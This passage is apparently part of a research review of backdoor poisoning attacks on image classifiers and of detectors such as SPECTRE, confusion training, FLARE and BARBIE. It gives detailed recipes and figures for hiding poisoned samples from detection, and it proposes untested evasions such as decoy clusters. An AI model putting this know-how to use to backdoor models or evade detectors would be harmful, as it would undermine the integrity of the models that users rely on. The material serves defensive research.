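The second version, softFLIP, skips the rounding. It applies to knowledge distillation, in which a user trains a "student" model on clean images, using the output probabilities of an existing "teacher" model as labels. The user therefore expects soft labels, and the attacker supplies them as the teacher's outputs.

Researchers had regarded distillation as a defence against backdoors, since the student is not trained on triggered images. Jha and colleagues confirmed this for ordinary attacks. A teacher that classified more than 99% of triggered trucks as deer produced a student that misclassified only 0.2% of them that way. With softFLIP, the backdoor reached the student, and the trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success was better than with FLIP.

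The attacker controls the strength of the attack by mixing each image's true label (weight α) with the soft label from the second step (weight 1 − α). Suppose the soft label for an image of a truck is 0.7 "deer" and 0.3 "truck". With α = 0.8, the final label is 0.14 "deer" and 0.86 "truck". Whenever α exceeds 0.5, the true class keeps the highest probability, so a user who checks only the top class of each label will find no errors. Jha and colleagues advise anyone who distils a shared model to screen the data with a filter such as SPECTRE.

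Ali and colleagues used soft labels to make the model unsure about the trigger. softFLIP instead applies them to images without a trigger, to steer the student's weights towards an expert's. That expert was trained on triggered images with ordinary "deer" labels, which normally leads to very confident predictions. Neither FLIP nor softFLIP measures or penalises low entropy, and the more closely either method reproduces the expert, the more of the expert's confidence the victim's model should have. Jha and colleagues did not test STRIP, but nothing in the design suggests that triggered inputs would pass it.

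## Adaptive blending and correctly labelled triggered samples, 2022 to 2023

Peng and colleagues tested partial relabelling only against STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Three months later, in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of poison against detectors that search latent representations. They presented a revised version at ICLR 2023 as *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Both the attacks and the results changed between the two versions.

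Earlier attackers had hidden the latent-space trace by controlling training. TaCT, the source-specific attack, needed only poisoned data, but SPECTRE and SCAn still found its payload samples. Qi and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data can also hide the trace.

### What the correctly labelled samples do

The attacker adds the trigger to randomly chosen training images. Some of these become payload samples, and the others become regularization samples, which keep their true labels. The conservatism ratio η is the regularization samples' share of the total:

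η = N_reg / (N_reg + N_pay)

With 150 payload samples, a ratio of 1/2 requires 150 regularization samples and a ratio of 2/3 requires 300. Because the ratio is the same for every image, the attacker doesn't need the private model that Peng and colleagues used.

Qi and colleagues attribute latent separation to the dominance of the trigger and the use of a shortcut, and the regularization samples address both. In an ordinary attack, strengthening the trigger's signal always lowers the training loss. But when a triggered image of a ship is still labelled "ship", a stronger signal raises the loss on that image.

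If the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of sample, the two effects balance when the target class's probability equals its share of the labels, as with partial relabelling. Here that share is 1 − η, so when η is 1/2, the trigger stops growing stronger once the target class's probability reaches 0.5.

The shortcut is a rule such as "anything with the trigger is a bird". Regularization samples make that rule wrong for at least half of the triggered images. TaCT's cover samples also break it, but leave another simple rule intact, "a truck with the trigger is a bird". Qi and colleagues draw their samples at random from many classes, so no rule about classes fits the labels. The network has to use details of individual images, which should make its representations of payload samples depend more on their ordinary content.

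A network could instead memorise the 150 payload images one by one, in which case it might not place them among real members of the target class.

### Weaker triggers in training than at test

Regularization samples also limit the attack success rate (ASR). Qi and colleagues estimate that, if the trigger is the same in training and testing, the ASR will be close to 1 − η, the payload samples' share of all triggered samples. In the first version of the paper, a blended trigger with η = 1/2 succeeded on 52.1% to 54.9% of inputs across three runs.

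To raise the success rate, Qi and colleagues use an asymmetric trigger, which is weaker in the poisoned training data than in the attack. Chen, Liu and colleagues had done this in 2017 to hide the trigger from people, with a tenfold difference in opacity. Qi and colleagues found that a much smaller difference was enough. Training at an opacity of 0.2 and attacking at 0.25 raised ASR to 82.7%. The balance at a probability of 0.5 may explain this, because a slightly stronger trigger changes many predictions if the target class and the true class are almost tied on a typical triggered image.

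They also vary the trigger between training samples. When every payload sample carries the same pattern, the samples share a shift in the latent space, which Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering are designed to detect. Giving each sample a different part of the trigger makes the shifts point in different directions. At test time the attacker applies several parts at once, and their effects add up.

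### Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch

Qi and colleagues built two attacks in this way. These are the settings of the final version:

| | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism ratio | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Payload samples | 150 | 150 |
| Regularization samples | 150 | 300 |
| Trigger in training | a random half of the 16 pieces of an image, at opacity 0.15 | one of four patches, at low opacity (for example 0.5) |
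| Trigger at test | the whole image, at opacity 0.2 | two of the four patches, fully opaque |

Adaptive-Blend starts from the ordinary blended attack, which had the lowest silhouette score of the six established attacks measured. It cuts the trigger image into a 4×4 grid and blends only half of the pieces into each training image. If each image gets exactly eight pieces, there are 12,870 possible combinations, and two images share four pieces on average. The pieces are blended at three-quarters of the opacity used at test time, so each training image carries 37.5% of the test-time trigger.

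Patches usually cause stronger separation, so Adaptive-Patch uses a higher conservatism ratio. The 450 triggered images are divided among four patches, so each patch appears on about 112 images, of which only about 38 have the target label. Qi and colleagues concede that the patches are easier to see. Adaptive-Patch applies two patches at test time, similar to how Peng and colleagues stacked triggers to restore the success rate.

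### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The 150 payload samples made up 0.3% of the training set, and each result is an average over three runs. Without a defence, ASR was 76.5% for Adaptive-Blend and 97.5% for Adaptive-Patch. Clean accuracy was 91.6% and 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on clean data.

| Detector | Adaptive-Blend: elimination | Adaptive-Blend: ASR after retraining | Adaptive-Patch: elimination | Adaptive-Patch: ASR after retraining |
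|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE gives the clearest comparison. It removed between 96.4% and 100% of the payload samples from each of the six earlier attacks. One of these was Nguyen and Tran's input-aware trigger, which Qi and colleagues used to poison the data for a network that the attacker did not train. The backdoor worked on 97.5% of inputs, but SPECTRE removed 99.8% of its payload samples. Varying the trigger from image to image therefore did not hide the poison in the latent space in this setting.

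SPECTRE's 0% elimination rate against Adaptive-Patch is lower than random deletion from the target class would produce. In these tests, SPECTRE deleted 225 samples from the class it ranked most suspicious. The target class had about 5,150 samples, so deleting 225 of them at random would remove six or seven payload samples. SPECTRE removed none on average over three runs, which suggests that it chose the wrong class every time. If so, the result shows that the target class no longer stood out from the others, but not how well SPECTRE could have found the payload samples within it.

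Other researchers have run SPECTRE without this step. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) deleted samples from every class, which discards more clean data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) searched only the target class, which a real defender would not know. Either setting would have shown whether Adaptive-Patch hides individual samples as well as the class.

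Spectral Signatures avoids the problem because it deletes 225 samples from every class. It removed about 20 payload samples of Adaptive-Blend and 15 of Adaptive-Patch, two to three times as many as random deletion would have. So some signal remained along the direction it examined, but far too little to remove the backdoor.

The silhouette scores are consistent with this. Adaptive-Blend scored 0.11 and Adaptive-Patch scored 0.09, close to the 0 that indicates complete overlap, while all six earlier attacks scored above 0.25.

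### Testing the components separately

To test whether the attack needs both components, Qi and colleagues removed them from Adaptive-Blend one at a time and reran SPECTRE. All versions in the table have 150 payload samples.

| Version | ASR before defence | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blended attack | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Weaker, varied triggers in training only | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
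| Regularization samples only | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Both (Adaptive-Blend) | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The regularization samples hide the poison better than the weaker triggers do. On their own, they reduce SPECTRE's elimination rate from 96.4% to 28.0%, while the weaker triggers reduce it only to 67.3%. But the regularization samples also lower ASR by 37 percentage points, and the asymmetric trigger restores about 24 of those. The asymmetric trigger also makes the payload samples harder to find, presumably because they no longer share a single strong shift.

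With the weaker triggers alone, SPECTRE misses a third of the poison and about 49 payload samples survive, but the attack success rate after retraining is only 9.1%. An ordinary blended trigger succeeds on 69.7% of inputs with 50 samples. Half a trigger at lower opacity evidently needs more samples to work.

The patch experiments in the first version of the paper also show that the regularization samples matter. Qi and colleagues added one of four patches to each of 250 images and labelled them all as the target class. SPECTRE removed 99.2% of them in all three runs. When they added 500 regularization samples, SPECTRE removed none of the 250 in two runs and 67.6% in the third, where ASR fell from 93.3% to 17.3%. The final version reports only averages for its main results, so Adaptive-Blend's elimination rate of 6.9% may also come mostly from one run.

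Regularization samples also made an existing attack harder to defend against. M-Way, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019 for models trained jointly by many participants, uses several separate pixels as triggers. It had an ASR of 87.7% on CIFAR-10, and three of the four latent-space detectors brought this below 5% after retraining. When Qi and colleagues added 150 regularization samples, ASR before any defence fell to 73.8%, but none of the detectors brought it below 62%. SPECTRE's elimination rate fell from 64.0% to 10.0%.

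### How much poison the attacks can use

Simply using less poison did not hide the ordinary blended attack. SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poisoned samples when there were only 50. The adaptive attacks stayed hidden with that few samples, but Adaptive-Blend hardly worked.

| Payload samples | Adaptive-Blend: ASR | Adaptive-Blend: removed by SPECTRE | Adaptive-Patch: ASR | Adaptive-Patch: removed by SPECTRE |
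|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.1% | 2.0% | 75.1% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 58.2% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

More poisoned samples make the attacks easier to detect. Qi and colleagues increased the number of payload samples to 1,000, with regularization samples in proportion, and both attacks lost much of their stealth near that number. They explain that the network sees the pattern so often that it eventually learns a strong signal for it, despite the regularization samples. For Adaptive-Blend, they report elimination rates below 30% for up to 200 payload samples. Its useful range on CIFAR-10 is therefore narrow, from above 50 payload samples to a few hundred at most.

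In the first version of the paper, Adaptive-Blend used 250 payload samples, 250 regularization samples and the full trigger in both training and testing. SPECTRE removed between 94.0% and 96.4% of the payload samples in the three runs, and ASR fell to about 3%. The final version's test with regularization samples alone used almost the same attack but with 150 payload samples, and SPECTRE removed only 28.0% of them. If nothing else important changed between the two experiments, adding 100 payload samples turned partial evasion into almost complete detection.

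An attacker who submits data to a large public collection may not know how much of it the victim will use. They would have to aim for this range without being able to measure the result, although training a private model on similar data would help.

### Other networks and datasets

Qi and colleagues repeated the tests on GTSRB, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and two other networks. They report that the attacks still evade latent-space defences, but Spectral Signatures did much better in some of these settings. On VGG-16, it removed more than half of the payload samples. On GTSRB, in the first version of the paper, it removed 61.1% of the blended attack's payload samples and 74.4% of the patch attack's. After retraining, ASR fell from 48.9% to 30.8% for the blended attack and from 63.1% to 19.4% for the patch attack.

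Spectral Signatures also deleted about a quarter of the clean GTSRB data, a heavy loss for the defender. Because its quota is fixed, it could have removed much of the poison in a small class by chance. Clean accuracy still fell by only about one percentage point, from 97.7% to 96.7% for the blended attack. A defender with plenty of data might accept these losses.

SPECTRE removed no poison from either adaptive attack on GTSRB. This is weak evidence that the adaptive design works, since SPECTRE also missed TaCT and the ordinary blended attack on that dataset. Even with all the poison left in, retraining changed the ASR considerably. It fell from 48.9% to 39.2% for the adaptive blended attack and rose from 63.1% to 72.2% for the adaptive patch attack. Differences of a few points in the CIFAR-10 results, such as the rise from 76.5% to 78.2% after SCAn, are therefore probably noise.

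The latent space has 64 dimensions in ResNet-20, 512 in VGG-16 and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2. SCAn did not finish within two hours on MobileNet-V2, so Qi and colleagues reduced the representations to the 128 dimensions with the most variation before running SCAn. This may have weakened the detector, because it discards the directions in which clean samples hardly vary, where SCAn is most sensitive.

The first version also tested defences that don't search the latent space. Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside the 500 training samples with the lowest losses early in training, on the assumption that networks learn backdoors faster than their main task. It isolated almost none of the payload samples. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the regularization samples, which make the backdoor harder to learn and so slow the fall in loss. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. It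 lowered clean accuracy to about 80%, but the patch attack still had an ASR of at least 63.3%.

Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, was more successful. It reduced the patch attack's ASR to between 1.6% and 3.9% in all three runs, and left the blended attack's at 27.4%, 48.8% and 1.3%. Qi and colleagues describe the blended attack as keeping a high ASR, which is true of the 48.8% run and perhaps the 27.4% run. A defender who found none of the patch attack's payload samples in the training data could still remove its backdoor from the finished model.

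### The difference that remains

Payload samples that evade a particular detector may still be distinguishable from clean ones. To check, Qi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separated poisoned from clean samples in the target class. No real defender could run this test, because it requires knowing which samples are poisoned. They then plotted every sample's distance from the boundary.

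The two groups were clearly separated for the ordinary attacks, but much closer and overlapping for the adaptive ones. The first version of the paper says that the classifier could not separate the groups under the adaptive attacks. The final version makes the weaker claim that a difference between the two distributions remains but is greatly reduced.

Part of that difference could be an artefact. The plots appear to show the same samples that the classifier used to find its boundary, and in 64 dimensions it can exploit accidental differences between 150 payload samples and about 5,000 clean ones. If both groups came from exactly the same distribution, the apparent distance between their means along the best direction would still be about

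√(64/150 + 64/5000) ≈ 0.66

standard deviations. To rule this out, one could find the boundary with half of the samples and measure the distances on the other half.

The silhouette scores and Spectral Signatures results don't depend on such fitting, and they also point to a small remaining difference. Qi and colleagues present their attacks as counterexamples to the assumption that backdoors always cause a separation that existing detectors can use. They leave open whether an attacker who only poisons data could make payload and clean samples completely indistinguishable.

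## Is latent separability necessary? Defences and arguments, 2023 to 2026

The adaptive attacks left a small difference between payload samples and clean samples of the target class. Whether this counts for or against latent separability depends on which of three claims is meant:

- Every backdoor separates poisoned from clean samples in the last hidden layer.
- Every poison-only backdoor with a high attack success rate (ASR) separates them in at least one layer.
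- A defender who does not know which samples are poisoned can find the separation.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a backdoor must separate triggered from clean representations in the last layer. Attackers who control training had already made the two overlap almost completely there, and the adaptive attacks came close to the same overlap using only poisoned data.

The claim that clean and poisoned images separate in at least one layer is almost trivial if any difference counts. The trigger is in the image, so anyone who knows what the patch looks like can find the poisoned images by checking their pixels. The early layers probably still carry most of this information, even if the last layer doesn't. The claim is useful to a defender only if some layer separates the two groups clearly enough to find the poisoned images without knowing the trigger.

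### The same attacks on a larger network

Qi, Xie and colleagues, who designed the adaptive attacks, also developed a defence against them called confusion training. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), they tested both attacks on a standard ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters. The main experiments with the adaptive attacks had used a small ResNet-20 with about 270,000. The table gives elimination rates, with sacrifice rates in brackets.

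| Detector | CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0% (3.6%) | 0% (2.8%) | 0% (6.9%) | 0% (4.1%) |
| SCAn | 0% (1.6%) | 0% (2.0%) | 0% (0.8%) | 0% (0.8%) |
| Spectral Signatures | 51.6% (4.4%) | 1.1% (4.5%) | 43.4% (17.9%) | 64.7% (25.4%) |
| SPECTRE | 90.2% (2.0%) | 77.8% (2.0%) | 0% (3.5%) | 0% (3.7%) |
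| Confusion training | 96.2% (3.5%) | 96.0% (2.8%) | 98.3% (1.6%) | 94.2% (2.6%) |

On the small network, SPECTRE removed 6.9% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples and none of Adaptive-Patch's. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, it found most of them. Part of the improvement comes from a larger deletion budget. At a sacrifice rate of 2.0%, SPECTRE deleted about 1,000 clean images, compared with only 225 images in total in the earlier tests. But even if all these deletions fell in the target class, random deletion would remove only about a fifth of the poison. The last layer of the larger network therefore separates poisoned images from clean ones, and Qi and colleagues' plots of the representations show the same separation for Adaptive-Blend.

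This weakens the adaptive attacks as counterexamples. They show that a backdoor need not separate clearly in the last layer of a ResNet-20, but the same poison can separate in another network. Since the defender chooses the screening network, an attacker cannot count on the poison staying hidden. However, screening with the larger network is not reliable either. With it, SPECTRE found nothing on GTSRB, and SCAn removed none of TaCT's payload samples from CIFAR-10, although it had removed all of them with the small network.

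### Confusion training

All the older detectors train a model in the usual way and then look for traces of poison. Qi and colleagues point out that the defender controls training and can use it to create a difference. Their method, confusion training, makes the model forget how to classify ordinary images while it keeps the backdoor. The defender needs a small set of clean images, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and proceeds as follows:

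1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training with two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data, with the labels supplied. The other comes from the clean set, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each image.
3. Remove the suspect samples with the highest losses and repeat the training on the rest, so that poison makes up a growing share of the data.
4. Flag a sample if the final model's prediction matches its label. To limit false alarms, do this only in classes that a statistical test similar to SCAn's picks out as possible targets.

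The loss in the second step is

L = [L_suspect + (λ − 1) L_confusion] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so the wrongly labelled batch always counts for more. With λ = 10, for example, it would have nine times the weight of the suspect batch. The wrong labels destroy the link between a truck's appearance and the label "truck". They do not affect the link between the trigger and "bird", because no image in the clean set carries the trigger. In the end the model gets most clean samples wrong and most poisoned samples "right".

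The defender draws new wrong labels at every step because, with fixed labels, a large network could memorise both batches, and its predictions would then match the labels of the entire dataset. The wrong labels always exclude the true one, so the model does worse than chance on clean images, which helps keep the false alarm rate below 10% for ten classes. The clean images don't need to come with labels, since the ordinary model from the first step can label them.

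The adaptive attacks' regularization samples probably offer little protection here. In Adaptive-Blend, 150 triggered images carry the target label, and another 150 keep their true labels, spread over ten classes at about 15 per class. A network that can no longer recognise trucks cannot learn that some triggered trucks keep the label "truck". Its best prediction for any triggered image is the target class, which is correct more than ten times as often as any other label.

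If the attacks again used 150 payload samples, an elimination rate of 96% leaves about six. Confusion training also deletes about 1,750 clean CIFAR-10 images when defending against Adaptive-Blend, so more than nine in ten of the images it deletes are clean. On data with no poison, it deletes 2.2% of CIFAR-10 and 3.3% of GTSRB.

These results support the claim that a defender can find the poison, but they provide little evidence about latent separability under ordinary training, because confusion training uses predictions rather than representations and creates the difference it measures. The threat model allows for an attacker who may know about the defence, and Qi and colleagues also discuss attacks adapted to it. However, the defence's clearest known weakness is against two older types of attack.

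### Attacks without a single target class

In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one, and images of the last class to class 0. In an untargeted attack, the attacker gives each triggered training image a random label, and the attack succeeds whenever the model misclassifies a triggered image. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested both types on a ResNet-18 with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table shows elimination rates on CIFAR-10 for three triggers, including WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

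| Trigger | Attack | Activation Clustering | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | single target | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch | all-to-all | 0.0% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Patch | untargeted | 0.7% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Blended | single target | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | all-to-all | 0.0% | 15.0% | 99.6% |
| Blended | untargeted | 0.0% | 10.5% | 99.4% |
| Warping | single target | 90.4% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
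| Warping | all-to-all | 0.0% | 12.0% | 95.8% |
| Warping | untargeted | 0.3% | 6.4% | 80.5% |

Confusion training makes the network forget what the classes look like. This protects the defence from regularization samples but also makes it fail when the attack's target label depends on the image's true class. To label a triggered truck as the class after "truck", the network must still recognise the truck. Once it has forgotten what trucks look like, it gets the poisoned samples wrong along with the clean ones. The defence also fails against the untargeted attack, because the trigger does not predict any particular label and the model has no backdoor rule to keep.

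A short calculation shows why the usual trace in the last layer is also missing. Suppose the trigger added the same vector to every latent representation and so changed the score of each class k by a fixed amount c_k. For a triggered image of class 0 to become class 1, c₁ − c₀ must exceed class 0's original lead over class 1, which is positive. By the same reasoning, c₂ − c₁ and so on, up to c₀ − c₉, must all be positive. But these ten differences add up to zero, so no shift common to all images can produce an all-to-all attack in the last layer. The poisoned samples under one label could still share a shift, because they all started in the same class.

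Hou and colleagues plotted the representations of 2,000 samples at different depths to look for separation. With the all-to-all patch, poisoned and clean samples were separate in layers such as the 6th and 10th but merged in deeper ones. With all-to-all warping, they were barely separated in most layers. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces the representations to two dimensions and can hide a separation, so they cannot prove that one is absent. Activation Clustering's failures are also weak evidence that separation is absent, because it failed to detect the ordinary blended trigger too.

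All-to-all attacks are still a problem for the claim that effective backdoors must be obvious in the last layer. The three in the table succeeded on 83% to 88% of triggered inputs. The untargeted results are less informative because random guessing among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, and a clean model already misclassified 69.6% of images with the blended trigger.

### Searching every layer with FLARE

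FLARE, a defence by Hou and colleagues, combines evidence from all hidden layers and needs no clean data. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each showing where one kind of feature appears in the image. The network's normalisation layers already store a typical mean and variance for each map. FLARE scores each activation by the height of the normal curve with that mean and variance at the activation's value, so unusually large or small activations get low scores. For each training sample, it joins the lowest score from every map into one vector.

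FLARE then reduces the vectors to a few dimensions and searches the whole dataset at once for dense groups. This matters for all-to-all attacks, which leave no clean class for comparison. Poisoned samples from all classes share trigger features in the earlier layers, so they can form one group there even though their labels differ.

The later layers can make detection harder because they separate clean samples of different classes. FLARE drops these layers one at a time until the largest group stays together. It then splits the data in two and measures how long each part remains a single group as the required density rises. A part's stability is λ_e − λ_s, where λ_s is the density at which it first appears as a separate group and λ_e is the density at which it breaks up. FLARE deletes the part with the higher stability, assuming that a shared trigger makes poisoned samples more alike than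 clean ones.

The results in the table support the claim that effective backdoors leave a separation in at least one layer and that a defender can find it. They do not support the claim about the last layer, because FLARE often has to discard that layer to work. Extracting and grouping the vectors added only 180 seconds to 1,365 seconds of ordinary training.

Against Adaptive-Patch, FLARE had an elimination rate of 92.1% and a sacrifice rate of 1.05%. But Hou and colleagues again poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, whereas the attack was designed for 150 payload samples and loses much of its stealth near 1,000. FLARE also missed 7.9% of the poisoned images, or about 395, and 150 payload samples were enough for an ASR of 97.5% on the small ResNet-20. A model retrained on FLARE's output might therefore still contain the backdoor.

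Hou and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 2% for five other attacks, with little effect on detection, but 2% is still 1,000 images. They did not test Adaptive-Blend, which might be harder to detect because each training image carries a different selection of trigger pieces, so the poisoned samples have less in common.

Adaptive-Patch was also designed to evade detectors that search the last layer, so results against it do not show how well FLARE would work against an attacker who knew its rules. Such an attacker could try to plant a decoy, such as many nearly identical images with correct labels. If the decoy formed the tightest group, FLARE might delete it and keep the payload samples.

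### Measuring dominance with BARBIE

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue in *BARBIE* that clustering and distances are the wrong measures, because an attacker can move poisoned representations closer to clean ones. The attack still depends on the trigger's influence on the prediction. Their detector, also called BARBIE, examines a finished model instead of a dataset and mixes latent representations much as STRIP mixes images.

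Let v_b be a representation that the model assigns to class b and v_k one that it assigns to class k. The relative competition score is the smallest β for which the rest of the network classifies the mixture

(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

as class k. Suppose v_b gives class b a lead of 6 over class k, v_k gives class k a lead of 4 over class b, and the leads average in proportion to the mixture. Class k wins when 4β exceeds 6(1 − β), so the score is 0.6. If v_b's lead were only 2, the score would be 0.33. A high score means that v_b is hard to override.

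In a first test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues computed the scores from real triggered images. The target class averaged 0.65 with an ordinary patch and 0.35 with Adaptive-Patch, while the two averages they highlight for a clean model were 0.52 and 0.44. The adaptive attack reversed the abnormality rather than removing it, because its triggered images gave way too easily.

BARBIE's detector works without images. For each class k, it uses gradient descent to find one representation that the model confidently classifies as k and another that also suppresses all other classes. The second is meant to bring out any hidden backdoor features. With ten classes, BARBIE computes 90 scores, then various averages, differences and measures of their spread, giving well over 100 indicators. It estimates the normal range of each indicator from clean models, widens the ranges to avoid false alarms, and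 flags models that fall outside them.

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 models with each attack on each of four image datasets. BARBIE flagged every Adaptive-Blend model, every Adaptive-Patch model on three of the datasets, and 99.6% of Adaptive-Patch models on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.7% of clean models. On two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, it again flagged every model with an adaptive attack, and wrongly flagged between 5% and 6% of clean models.

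These figures are the strongest evidence that the adaptive attacks leave a trace. But they show a difference between backdoored and clean models, not between payload and clean samples, so a defender who uses BARBIE learns that a model is bad but not which data to delete. The defender also needs clean reference models. Zhang and colleagues used 60 per dataset, 30% of the 200 clean models they had trained. They chose several of BARBIE's settings separately for each dataset, and the choice can greatly affect detection. On CIFAR-10, turning off the suppression of other classes reduced average detection from 96.8% to 41.3%. A defender with no backdoored models to test on would have trouble finding the right settings.

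Of the two newer defences, only BARBIE was tested against attacks that its designers built specifically to evade it. In one, the attacker penalises the squared distance between triggered representations and clean ones of the target class. In the other, the attacker uses different triggers for different images and spreads their representations apart, to try to stop BARBIE from recovering a typical representation. BARBIE flagged at least 99.7% of the models in every setting.

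Neither attack targets the score. An attacker who controls training could estimate the relative competition scores and penalise any that look abnormal. A poison-only attacker could try the simpler method of choosing an intermediate conservatism ratio, which might produce a normal average score because strong backdoors raise the average and Adaptive-Patch lowers it. The other indicators could still reveal the backdoor, but Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

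A better attack also seems possible. DRUPE, an attack on image encoders trained without labels, matches the distribution of triggered representations to that of clean ones. BARBIE flagged 98% to 99% of models backdoored by an older attack on such encoders, but only 74.4% and 86.0% of those backdoored by DRUPE in the two test settings. If the cryptographic assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues hold, no detector of BARBIE's kind can catch every backdoor. Their attack works even if the user can verify that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm.

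### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a natural feature using the dataset alone. As an example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet images of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". A model trained on these images tended to classify other objects as cats when they wore a hat. A dataset could easily contain cats in hats without any attacker.

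An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. If a backdoor is any small addition that reliably changes the prediction, then clean datasets contain many backdoors.

The argument rests on examples rather than a proof, and it leaves open whether triggers separate in latent space. Cats in hats may well form a distinct group there, but the group would look the same whether the images came from an attacker or a photographer. This challenges the claim that a defender can identify the poison, and it means that every defender has to assume something about the poison or the clean data.

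Confusion training treats a pattern as suspicious if it predicts labels in the suspect data but is missing from the trusted clean set. A rare natural feature could also be missing from that set, making clean samples look poisoned. FLARE assumes that the tightest group of samples is poisoned. On unpoisoned data, it deleted 0.01% of CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of Tiny-ImageNet, so it can wrongly remove natural groups, although this did little damage in these tests.

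Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the average margin by which models correctly predict the given labels of examples with some feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the benefit of one more example. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each extra picture helps the model recognise the others. Grass is a weak one. The attraction of this assumption is that it concerns what the attacker wants. If another feature of equal frequency were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger.

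To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training example improves the prediction for every other. Poisoned examples should improve predictions for one another more than clean ones do. The defence searches for groups with this property, scores each example, and deletes the 10% with the highest scores. In eight tests with patch-style and clean-label attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose to 83–85%, within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy fell by about two to three points. An earlier defence by Jin and colleagues removed the backdoor about as well in six of the eight tests and reduced accuracy less, but it did worse in the other two.

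The assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the training images carried the trigger patch. The backdoor was highly effective, but the trigger's strength was essentially zero when Khaddaj and colleagues trained models on random halves of the data. Each half already contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so the model learned nothing from one more. The strength became visible again when they trained on random subsets of 30% instead. They diagnosed the problem by measuring the effect of the poisoned images, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. A real defender would not know this and would have to try several subset sizes.

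The case also exposes a gap in the reasoning. If the model does badly on triggered images when trained without poison and well when trained with the full amount, its performance must rise steeply somewhere between the two. But that rise may not occur at the amount of poison the defender examines, and it may not be steeper than the rise for every natural feature.

Asymmetric triggers widen this gap because the attacker poisons the training data with a weaker version of the trigger and uses the full version at test time. The full trigger could be effective even if the weaker one had only a modest influence on training. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test their detector against this kind of attack.

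## What evasion costs in attack success, 2023 to 2026

Changes that hide a backdoor often weaken it too, so a detector can be useful even against an attacker who evades it. The drop in attack success rate (ASR) depends on when ASR is measured. ASR before defence is measured on a model trained on all the poisoned samples, and ASR after defence on the model that the defender retrains after a filter removes suspect samples. When STRIP filters test inputs, the model stays the same, so an attack succeeds only if the input passes the filter and the model assigns it to the target class.

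### The price of hiding from SPECTRE

Qi and colleagues measured the trade-off between evasion and attack success for Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10. They used 150 payload samples throughout and varied the number of regularization samples, which are triggered images that keep their true labels.

| Regularization samples | ASR before defence | Removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
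| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Without regularization samples, the attack has its highest success rate before defence, but SPECTRE reduces it to 9.1%. With 150 or 200 regularization samples, the success rate before defence is 12 to 15 percentage points lower, but the backdoor still works after retraining. Beyond 200, SPECTRE removes nothing, so adding more samples only weakens the attack.

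The 78.2% doesn't show that 200 samples are better than 150, because retraining changed the attack success rate by up to eight points even when SPECTRE removed no poison.

The asymmetric trigger, which is stronger at test time than in training, limits the loss in attack success. With 450 regularization samples, only a quarter of the triggered training images carry the target label. When Qi and colleagues used equal numbers of target-labeled and regularization samples, with the same trigger in training and testing, the ASR roughly matched the target-labeled share. If that held here, the ASR would be about 25%, but with the stronger test-time trigger it is 56.5%.

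The loss in attack success from evasion also varies between datasets and triggers. The next table compares each adaptive attack with an ordinary attack that uses the same number of payload samples.

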